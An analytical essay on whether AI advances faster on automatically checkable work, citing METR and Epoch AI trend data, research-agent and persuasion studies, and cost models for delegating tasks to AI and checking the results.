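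This selection probably makes the gap between fields look smaller than it is. In a benchmark for legal work, for example, the easiest questions to include are those with definite answers, such as the deadline for filing an appeal. Models might improve quickly on those questions while still giving clients poor advice, and law would then appear to be advancing like software. METR suggests that people may also tend to publish benchmarks for fields where progress is about to come, which would leave slow fields unmeasured and bias the comparison in the same direction. Similar trends across benchmarks are therefore weak evidence against premise 1.

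The alternative is to pay people to grade the work. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work on real projects from freelancing platforms with a human freelancer's (Epoch AI, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). Existing contests can also supply graders. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends doing the same in law, science and fiction.

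Human grades are also noisy. When Kwa and colleagues had people score fixes to METR's software, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at about 0.9, but the contractors' at only 0.5 to 0.6. Disagreement of that size could easily hide a small improvement in a field that relies on human judgment.

### Trends across fields

METR's comparison, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used separate data for Tesla's self-driving software.

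| Field | Time horizon at a 50% success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind but advancing at about the same speed. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon doubles six times in two years, growing 64-fold. A gap of 40 to 100 times is therefore about what one would expect from a field two years behind, which is also METR's estimate.

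The lack of a checker does not readily explain the delay either, because most of these benchmarks are easy to score. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR estimates that its measure of self-driving performance grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. A car on a public road can't start again after a crash, so the task fails Karpathy's "resettable" condition. But self-driving systems also differ from language models in their hardware, data and developers, and METR had only one self-driving system to examine.

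These figures cover models available by early to mid-2025, and METR called the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still reports the general finding of similar exponential trends at very different levels, and says that horizons across all economically valuable work probably span several orders of magnitude.

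Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern within software. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models scored lower on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their scores on both rose at a similar rate. This suggests that messy conditions can lower performance without slowing its growth. However, a program scored every task, so the comparison can't show what happens when developers have no checker.

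The clearest sign of a change in speed comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. Two separate straight lines described this progress best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, and one for earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

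The timing fits premise 1, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning at about that time. They also began letting models use more computing power on each answer, so the speed-up has at least two possible causes. Epoch AI adds that the three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, and that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. Finding out would require an equally long record of that work.

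Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate, even though a program scores the results. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. If so, automatic checking speeds up progress only on the kinds of task that developers choose to train on. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

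### Reports, articles and office work

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of hundreds of experts, covers realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 article, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts soon after the benchmark appeared, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Such quick progress on professional documents suggests that the lack of an exact checker does not hold models back severely.

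Epoch AI's explanation is that even this benchmark contains clean, closed-ended tasks, with much of the mess of ordinary work removed. Someone has already decided what document to produce and gathered the material for it. On that reading, defining the job is a bigger obstacle than producing a good document, and the important distinction may be between well-specified and loosely specified work. In the first section's terms, being well specified is different from being checkable, even if the two often go together.

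A researcher at Epoch AI gave agents three tasks from his own job to see how models performed on messier work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task.

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but its economic predictions were far from the original's.
- **Writing an article from survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable draft. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, it still had so many small faults that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.
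- **Copying a finished article to two websites.** One agent struggled to copy the text at all. Another copied the text but invented the footnotes.

He expected the rebuilt website to succeed first, with an even chance by late 2027, and the article last, around the end of 2028, although he found the article easier to do himself. He reasoned that developers earn less from writing and find improvements in it hard to measure. Because this forecast is based partly on premise 1, it can't count as evidence for it. The copying task fits the premise less well, since anyone can compare two versions of an article and see that the footnotes are wrong, yet he thought success would take until about mid-2028.

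### Research judgment

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared engineering and judgment within the same projects. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how language models adopt personas and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when tables of data have drifted from what a model expects. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

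The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The organisers had to fix one fault in the agent software, but otherwise did little beyond giving the agents more time and asking for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

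The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, close to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

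AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the work was under way. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model and to three outside reviewing tools, and the separate copy never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a signal for reinforcement learning. But they had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or rejected everything.

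The sample is small. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. The organisers published the reviews, so others can examine the grading.

A more serious problem for premise 1 is that the judgment and engineering tasks differed in more than checkability. Repairing a machine may take an hour, while the original research took months, and an agent might fail at any project of that length. Some failures also involved things that are trivial to check, but an easy check did not help when the agent ignored the result. Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

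The study measured performance only once, so it provides little evidence about the speed of progress. It can be roughly compared with *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which reported in January that three of the pair's four attempts at automated research had failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by an experimental venue for AI-written work. By August, Kirgis and colleagues' agents were completing the engineering but failing at the research itself. This is consistent with faster progress in the checkable part of the work, but the two groups used different models, software and standards of success.

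### Persuasion without an exact checker

No program can determine exactly how persuasive an argument is. If AI needed such a program to perform at expert level, people should still be better than AI at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with almost 7,000 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

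| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after further coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to prepare in advance and could earn bonuses for doing well. Their coaching included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

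Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Matching elite debaters is still expert performance, and the paper cites early AI systems that were no more persuasive than an average human communicator. Models have therefore improved greatly at persuasion, a field without an exact checker.

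The experiment can't show whether those gains came more slowly than gains in programming. Persuasion is also easier to measure than most judgment-heavy work. A questionnaire gives a noisy score a few minutes after each conversation, though every attempt requires a real person to persuade. By contrast, measuring the effect of the Brazilian market strategy even once would take years.

### Progress below the pass mark

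People who use models for research often report that each new one still falls short. They may be right that the work isn't good enough yet but miss that it is improving, because a pass-or-fail judgment doesn't show progress until the work is good enough to pass.

One researcher demonstrated this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit after seeing six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts.

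Almost no attempt produced a correct reproduction until GPT-5, so by that measure the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some late attempts failed because of tiny errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one.

When a model must meet every requirement on such a list, success is likely to come suddenly. A model that meets each of 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them in about 4% of attempts. If it meets each one 95% of the time, it meets them all in about 49% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 87%. Research judgment could be improving in the same way while reviewers continue to reject every paper.

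Whether it is improving remains an open question. Reproducing a published experiment is mostly programming, and its requirements can be counted, whereas there is no agreed list of requirements for a good research idea. The test therefore gives less reason to infer slow progress from repeated failure, but it is not evidence of fast progress at judgment. It also suggests that a task can look uncheckable because the attempts are poor. In 2023, nearly all the programs were wrong, so a checker would have had little to distinguish among them.

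### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on a set of benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

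Rank correlation ignores speed, so this result doesn't rule out a gap between fields. Suppose five successive models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a coding test, and 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 on a strategy test. The correlation is a perfect 1, although coding improved twenty times as much. Newer models also usually beat older ones at almost everything, so benchmarks that cover several years of releases will tend to rank models in a similar order. And because most benchmarks are easy to score, even a correlation between categories is usually between two kinds of checkable work.

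The correlation doesn't explain why so many abilities improve at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best account for differences between models. The first sum gave positive weight to every major benchmark and accounted for about half of the variation. The author describes two worlds that would produce this result. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them for each release because customers want them all.

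A second, much weaker sum gave agents' tasks more weight than vision and advanced mathematics, and its highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The author took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same split in most generations of Claude, though the shortfall in mathematics had narrowed to within a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mathematics and software both have excellent automatic checkers, so a lasting difference between them within one company's models must have some other cause, and the company's priorities are the obvious candidate.

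### Whether skill carries over

If skill carries over between fields, training on mathematics and code will also improve AI's judgment-heavy work, such as strategies and essays, even though that work has no checkers. If developers are instead paying for each ability separately, progress in that work depends on how much they spend on it and how much improvement the money can buy without a checker.

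An experiment can separate these by training a model only on checkable problems and testing it on other work. The training method also matters, because a model that imitates worked solutions may change differently from one that learns from scores. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, therefore trained both kinds of model on mathematics in a controlled study. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and the gains carried over unevenly to other work.

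Those models were small, and the largest commercial ones may generalise better. Epoch AI reports two encouraging signs from August 2026. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also did nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both tasks have definite answers, however, so these results show skill moving from one checkable task to another. Epoch AI still lists how far skill carries over to harder-to-verify work as an open question.

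Checkability probably explains part of the recent acceleration in mathematics and programming, since the speed-up coincided with heavier training against automatic checkers. It explains less of why some fields are ahead of others. Computer use was about two years behind programming even though its benchmarks are also easy to score, Claude's results differ between two fields with excellent checkers, and software attracts far more money than writing. The evidence doesn't support putting a specific percentage on checkability's share.

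A better estimate is possible because developers still offer some older models and researchers have kept the output of others. Editors could grade articles by models from 2023 to 2026 without knowing which model wrote each one, and lawyers or doctors could do the same for written advice. If the quality of the articles and advice rose steadily while scores in mathematics and programming rose faster after late 2024, premise 1 would have much stronger support. If the articles and advice also improved faster after late 2024, that would suggest carry-over or parallel investment.

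## When checking costs make delegation pay

Premise 2 is that people delegate a task sooner when they can easily check the result. Checking is only one of the burdens of delegating, and how much it matters depends on the others.

### Adding up the costs

A person who delegates a task has to instruct the AI, check the result and repair any faults the check reveals. Some errors get past the check and do damage later. Doing the task by hand usually takes longer, and people make mistakes too. Delegating with a check is the better choice when

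I + V + qdR + q(1 − d)L < M + eL.

On the left, I is the cost of instructing and running the AI, V is the cost of checking and R is the cost of a repair. The AI's attempt is wrong with probability q, and the check catches a share d of the wrong attempts. On the right, M is the cost of doing the task by hand, and e is the chance that the person makes an error nobody notices. L is the loss from an unnoticed error, whether the AI or the person made it. The formula assumes that repairs succeed and that the check never rejects good work. Each false reject would add the cost of a needless repair.

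The table applies the formula to the billing bug and the Brazilian strategy, with invented figures. All costs are in hours of work.

| | Billing bug | Brazilian strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand (M) | 6 | 80 |
| Instructing the AI (I) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Checking (V) | 0.25 | 32 |
| Repair (R) | 6 | 80 |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the AI is wrong (q) | 30% | 60% |
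| Share of its errors the check catches (d) | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of an uncaught human error (e) | 5% | 30% |
| **Expected cost of delegating** | **about 3** | **about 415** |
| **Expected cost by hand** | **7** | **380** |

Delegating is much better than doing the work by hand for the bug, and slightly worse for the strategy. The 32 hours of checking make up less than a tenth of the expected hours for delegating the strategy. Most of the rest come from bad strategies that the directors fail to recognise, so a quick check that misses most errors does little to help delegation. Halving the checking time would still leave delegation worse than doing the work by hand. But if the directors spent the same time checking and caught 50% of the bad strategies instead of 40%, the expected total for delegating would fall to 360 hours, and delegation would be better.

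The quarter of an hour for the bug also leaves out the time needed to write the tests. If writing them took ten hours and the company used them only once, delegating would take about 13 hours and the programmer should do the repair herself. If the company used them for fifty repairs, writing them would add only 12 minutes to each. Automatic checkers are therefore more worthwhile for work that a company does repeatedly.

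A person can also delegate and skip the check. Checking is worthwhile only if

V < qd(L − R),

which means that the check must cost less than it saves on average by catching errors before they do damage. For the bug, a quarter of an hour of checking saves almost four hours. But if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the same check would save less than eight minutes and would no longer pay. Checking costs therefore matter most while models are unreliable. The difficulty is that people need to know the error rate before they can safely stop checking, and they usually learn it by checking many earlier results.

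### When worker and employer face different costs

An employee who lets an error through may lose much less than the employer does. Huang and colleagues build their model around this difference. A worker chooses a probability x of delegating a task and, if the AI does it, a checking effort s between 0 and 1. When the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance of a correct result is

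P = (1 − x)h + x[a + (1 − a) × d(s) × h],

where h is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, a is the AI's chance, and d(s) is the share of AI errors the worker finds with effort s. In the paper's main example,

d(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs).

The number α measures how good the worker is at finding the AI's errors. Checking has diminishing returns. With α = 1, a worker finds half of the errors with an effort of 0.5, but only two thirds with an effort of 1.

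The example's values are illustrative. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure costs them 6 and 12. Checking costs the worker s, running the AI costs nothing, and the employer bears 0.3 of the cost of the worker's effort. If the task costs the worker 3 to do by hand, the worker's payoff from manual work is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5.

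The table gives the results for each way of working.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's effort cost | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (α = 1) | about 80% | about 1.2 | about 3.9 | about 8.4 |

Unchecked delegation saves the worker 3 in effort, and the worker loses only 1.4 from the drop in success. The employer loses 2.6 from the same drop and recovers just 0.9 of it from the saving in effort. The worker can therefore gain from delegating while the employer loses, even if the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and isn't careless.

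A worker with α = 1 does better still by checking. Redoing a failed task costs 3 and has a 75% chance of turning the failure into a success, which is worth 14 more, so finding an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 3 = 7.5. Since the AI is wrong 35% of the time, checking with effort s gains the worker 0.35 × 7.5 × d(s), or 2.625 × d(s), at a cost of s. The net gain is largest at an effort of about 0.65, which catches 56% of the errors.

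A worker who is bad at checking may do best not to check at all. At zero effort, the marginal benefit of checking is 5.25α and the marginal cost is 1, so checking isn't worthwhile if α is below about 0.19. The employer does better with delegation than with manual work only when α is above about 0.37. Between those two values, the worker checks the AI's output but not well enough to make up for the AI's lower success rate.

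### Abrupt switches

The payoffs in this model are linear in x, the probability of delegating. If delegating one task is worth even slightly more than doing it by hand, delegating every such task is best. A worker therefore switches from no delegation to complete delegation at a single point.

A worker who can't check at all switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything when the manual cost reaches 1.4, which equals the worker's loss from using a less accurate AI. Raising the cost from 1.39 to 1.41 therefore barely changes the worker's payoff, but it lowers the employer's from about 7.1 to 4.9.

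A better AI can cause the same switch. If the manual cost is 1.2, this worker does the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. At 70%, the worker starts delegating, which reduces the employer's payoff from about 7.1 to 6.2. Better checking can also lower the employer's payoff, though by less. At a manual cost of 1, a worker switches from manual work to checked delegation when α reaches about 0.35, and the payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0.

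Such sharp switches result partly from the simplifications. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the time. A company's employees would also differ in ability and switch at different points, so its total use of AI might change gradually.

Employers can reduce the problem if they can observe checking and pay for it. With a manual cost of 3, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the α above which checking is worthwhile from 0.19 to about 0.15.

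The model supports premise 2 only for some tasks. When manual work costs more than 1.4, the worker delegates regardless of checking ability, and α affects only whether and how carefully the worker checks. Below 1.4, the worker delegates only if checking works well enough. Cheap, effective checking therefore leads to earlier delegation mainly on tasks where the AI is less accurate than the person and manual work isn't too laborious.

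Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. According to the model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on a difference of one case, because the clinician got 15 right with the AI and the AI alone got 14. The clinician also had the AI's answer while diagnosing, which may differ from handing over a case and checking the result. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model, not a test of it.

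### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They define the cost of automating a task as

H / (K × (A + P)),

where H stands for how much must be measured to do the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private data. A company gains by automating when this cost is below the wage it would otherwise pay. Checking has its own threshold, which is the most that anyone is willing to spend on it. The cost to compare with that threshold is w × t / S, the formula from the first section, in which t is the time until the outcome is known, S is the checker's experience and w is the value of the checker's time.

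The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The paper doesn't assign occupations to the zones, so the examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate than to pay a person? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Programmer fixing bugs in well-tested code |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Consultant writing market-entry strategies |
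| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Plumber repairing a leak |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Diplomat building trust with a foreign government |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are worth automating, 50 are affordable to check, and 40 are both. The gap is 10 percentage points, but 20 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone because they are worth automating but too expensive to check. The gap understates the risk because it also subtracts the 10 tasks that are affordable to check but not worth automating. The paper acknowledges this and treats the gap as a rough gauge.

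The checking formula also combines two costs that the delegation condition separates. It assigns an extremely high checking cost to a venture capital investment because the outcome takes years to appear, although the investor spends little of that time checking. The paper's reason is that whoever approves the investment remains liable until the outcome is known. But the formula would also assign a high checking cost to a garden design whose trees take ten years to grow, even if a poor design would do little harm.

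Catalini and colleagues conclude that the measurability gap will widen as computing power grows. In their simplified model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by K, so every task becomes cheap to automate if K grows enough. This follows from the formula rather than from evidence, and factoring very large numbers suggests that some tasks may resist any practical increase in computing power.

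The slow growth of human checking capacity is also largely an assumption. In the simplified model, people gain experience through hands-on work and simulated practice, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. Because their time is limited, their experience has a ceiling. For example, someone who spends half their time on hands-on work and loses 10% of their experience a year ends up with five years' worth (0.5 / 0.1). If AI takes over four fifths of that work and nothing replaces the practice, their experience eventually falls to one year's worth and checking takes them five times as much effort. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop because it would most affect people starting their careers.

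This equation assumes that people gain no experience from checking AI output. That seems too pessimistic, since a programmer who reviews an agent's code all day probably learns something, though she might learn less than by writing code herself. The paper also counts a check as machine work once it becomes fully measurable, as a unit test is, so by definition some improvements in checking don't increase human capacity. Better tools can still shorten the wait for results in the model, and stricter liability can raise checking budgets. Whether the gap widens depends on how these effects compare with the growth in what AI can do, and the paper doesn't measure that comparison. It expects AI checkers to share the blind spots of the systems they check, but it also assumes the size of that effect instead of measuring it.

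### Where machine and human checks differ

Both machines and people can often check programming work easily, so we can't use programming to tell which kind of checking matters for delegation. Tasks that are easy for only one of them to check are more useful for this.

A person choosing a picture for a birthday invitation can accept or reject one at a glance, but no program can determine exactly whether the picture is charming. Premise 2 implies that people would delegate making such pictures early, even without an automatic checker. Catalini and colleagues count images among the first widely adopted uses of AI, which is consistent with this prediction, but they give no figures for how early people adopted them or how long they spent checking.

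How hard an image is to check depends on its use. A magazine editor can see at once whether a drawing of a heart is attractive, but a medical publisher needs an expert to confirm that the blood vessels are in the right places. It is therefore misleading to rate a whole field, such as illustration, as easy or hard to check.

A proof assistant can check a proof automatically, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the right one. Suppose a billing company asks for a program with a proof that it never charges a customer twice for the same order. A program that never charges anybody would meet that requirement, and the proof assistant would accept a valid proof of it. Somebody has to notice that the theorem should also require one charge for each order.

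The proof assistant still saves a lot of work, because reading a ten-line theorem takes far less time than checking thousands of lines of code by hand. But the reader has to understand both the billing rules and the formal language, and the proof assistant will never catch an omission from the theorem. Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs as easy to verify, which is reasonable when mathematicians already agree on the statement. A company that needs a new theorem for each program has to check the statement every time.

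A long record of good results can also replace checking, as it did for the backgammon experts who relied on TD-Gammon. The program's automatic scores helped them indirectly, by making it skilled. In the delegation condition, its low error rate made up for how much work checking would have taken.

Premise 2 therefore depends on how much effort a person needs to check the output for a particular use, and an automatic checker is only one way to reduce that effort. This also limits premise 3. The same checker can help with both training and delegation when its result is close to what the person needs to know, as with the billing tests. With pictures, delegation can come first, and developers need another source of training scores, such as people's choices between images. Models could become very good at proofs while companies still hesitated to use the results.

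### Stakes and reversibility

Even a cheap and accurate check may not make delegation worthwhile when a mistake would be disastrous. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its repairs wrong and tests catch 95% of those. One repair in 400 then goes into use with an undetected error. If the error leads to $200 in refunds, the expected loss is 50 cents per repair. If it destroys customer records that have no backup and costs $2 million, the expected loss is $5,000 per repair.

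The higher figure does not necessarily favour doing the work by hand. If a programmer caused the same disaster once in 4,000 repairs, the expected loss would be $500 per repair, and paying her would probably be worthwhile. If she caused it once in 100 repairs, the expected loss would be $20,000 and the agent would be the safer choice. High stakes favour whichever method lets fewer errors through, which could increasingly be the agent as models and tests improve. *The atomic structure of work* (2026), by contrast, uses an index in which high business risk rules out automation, no matter how capable the AI is. That rule is an assumption about how companies behave, and a company that followed it would keep people on a task even after they had become a greater risk than the AI.

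High stakes can also lead to better checking. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for expert review in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the company responsible. Where the harm is spread thinly over many people and nobody is likely to sue, they expect companies to spend little on review and use the output unchecked. As in the model of worker and employer, the decision to check depends on how much of the loss falls on the person or company making it.

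Being able to undo a mistake reduces the loss from uncaught errors. The billing company could keep a backup and use the new program for 1% of its customers for a month. If a serious error appeared during the month, it would affect only those customers, and the company could go back to the old program. This trial is also a check, because it can reveal errors that nobody wrote a test for. A small trial works much less well for the Brazilian strategy. The company could open in one city first, but sales there might take years to show whether the plan was right, and by then a competitor might have taken the rest of the market.

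### What people build agents to do

Records of AI use offer some support for premise 2, but they don't measure how much effort checking takes. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared about 888,000 public files of instructions for AI agents with descriptions of the tasks in 748 occupations. How closely an occupation's tasks resembled the instructions was more strongly related to measures of what AI can do, including an index of how suitable tasks are for reinforcement learning, than to measures of chatbot use. They explain this by saying that configuring an agent takes effort, so people do it only where the agent will work reliably, while trying a chatbot takes little effort. Since reinforcement learning needs scored attempts, premises 1 and 2 together would produce roughly this pattern, but it can't show whether people chose those tasks because they were easy to check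 or because the models were good at them. Chatbot use is less tied to automatic checkers. Earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite found Claude conversations concentrated in software development and writing, and people can judge a short text by reading it. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the match with agent instructions was weaker where pay was higher, perhaps because the work is hard to specify in advance or because professionals can decide how quickly to automate it. The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and a public file doesn't prove that anyone relies on the agent. Other measures might rank occupations differently, since a review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found that methods of estimating exposure to AI often reach contradictory conclusions.

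## How long people take to check AI output

The delegation condition includes V, the time a person spends checking, and M, the time the same person would need to do the job by hand. The useful measure for delegation is the ratio V/M. If a programmer needs 60 minutes to make a repair and 15 minutes to check one, V/M is 0.25. If she only checks, she can get through at most four times as many repairs as she could make by hand. Spending another five minutes per repair on writing instructions lowers that limit to three times as many, and a faster AI does not raise it.

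People sometimes divide the time spent checking the work (V) by the time the AI takes to produce it (G). This ratio, V/G, rises whenever models get faster, even if people check as fast as before.

| AI's time per repair (G) | By hand (M) | Checking (V) | V/M | V/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 30 |

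V/G is still useful for planning because it shows how many people checking full time it takes to keep up with one agent that never stops. In the last row that is 30 people, so work will pile up unless the company runs the agent less, hires reviewers or stops checking some of the repairs. But the programmer gains as much from delegating one repair as she did in the first row, or slightly more, since she waits less.

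V/M also needs to be reported with the share of errors the check catches, because a one-minute glance at the repair would bring the ratio below 0.02 even if it caught none.

### Screen recordings

The most direct way to time checking is to watch people work. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. The tasks were short, with sessions averaging 12 minutes. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing or thinking in each segment.

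Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code. The share varied widely between people. The recordings also showed that a simpler measure, the time from a suggestion's appearance to the programmer's decision to accept it, understated checking time, because programmers often accepted code first and read it later. For suggestions they had put off checking, including the later reading raised the average checking time from about 3 seconds to 15.

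Mozannar and colleagues had no group working without Copilot, so they measured V but not M. M is harder to observe because people who delegate a task rarely do it by hand as well. A randomised trial can get around this by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI.

METR ran such a trial in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

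The researchers labelled a sample of the screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. When AI was available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI available, so reviewing and cleaning up took roughly 11% of the time the work would have taken without it (0.09 × 1.19).

That figure is probably too low for a fully delegated job. The developers used AI for parts of a task, rejected more than half of what it generated, and didn't use it in about a sixth of the recorded tasks where they could have. The figure also excludes time spent testing the code, which was counted separately.

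Even so, a low V/M does not guarantee that AI saves time. The developers in the trial spent little time on review compared with the length of the job, yet AI slowed them down. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the AI's unreliability contributed to the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Most developers reported making major changes to the AI's code. In the delegation condition, these burdens add to the time spent instructing and repairing as much as to the time spent checking.

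### Self-reports and estimates

Asking people how long something took requires much less labour than labelling recordings, but their answers can be consistently too high or too low. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%.

They were better at judging individual tasks. Their forecasts for tasks without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the times they later recorded. An experienced person's estimate of M can therefore help distinguish long tasks from short ones, even if they misjudge how much time AI saves. The times were self-reported too, but the researchers could compare them with the recordings, and they excluded from the activity analysis any tasks where the two differed by more than 20%.

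METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part for this reason, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Such tasks probably have a large M, so leaving them out hides some of the greatest savings. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026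 than in its first trial, but that the data are weak evidence of how much more.

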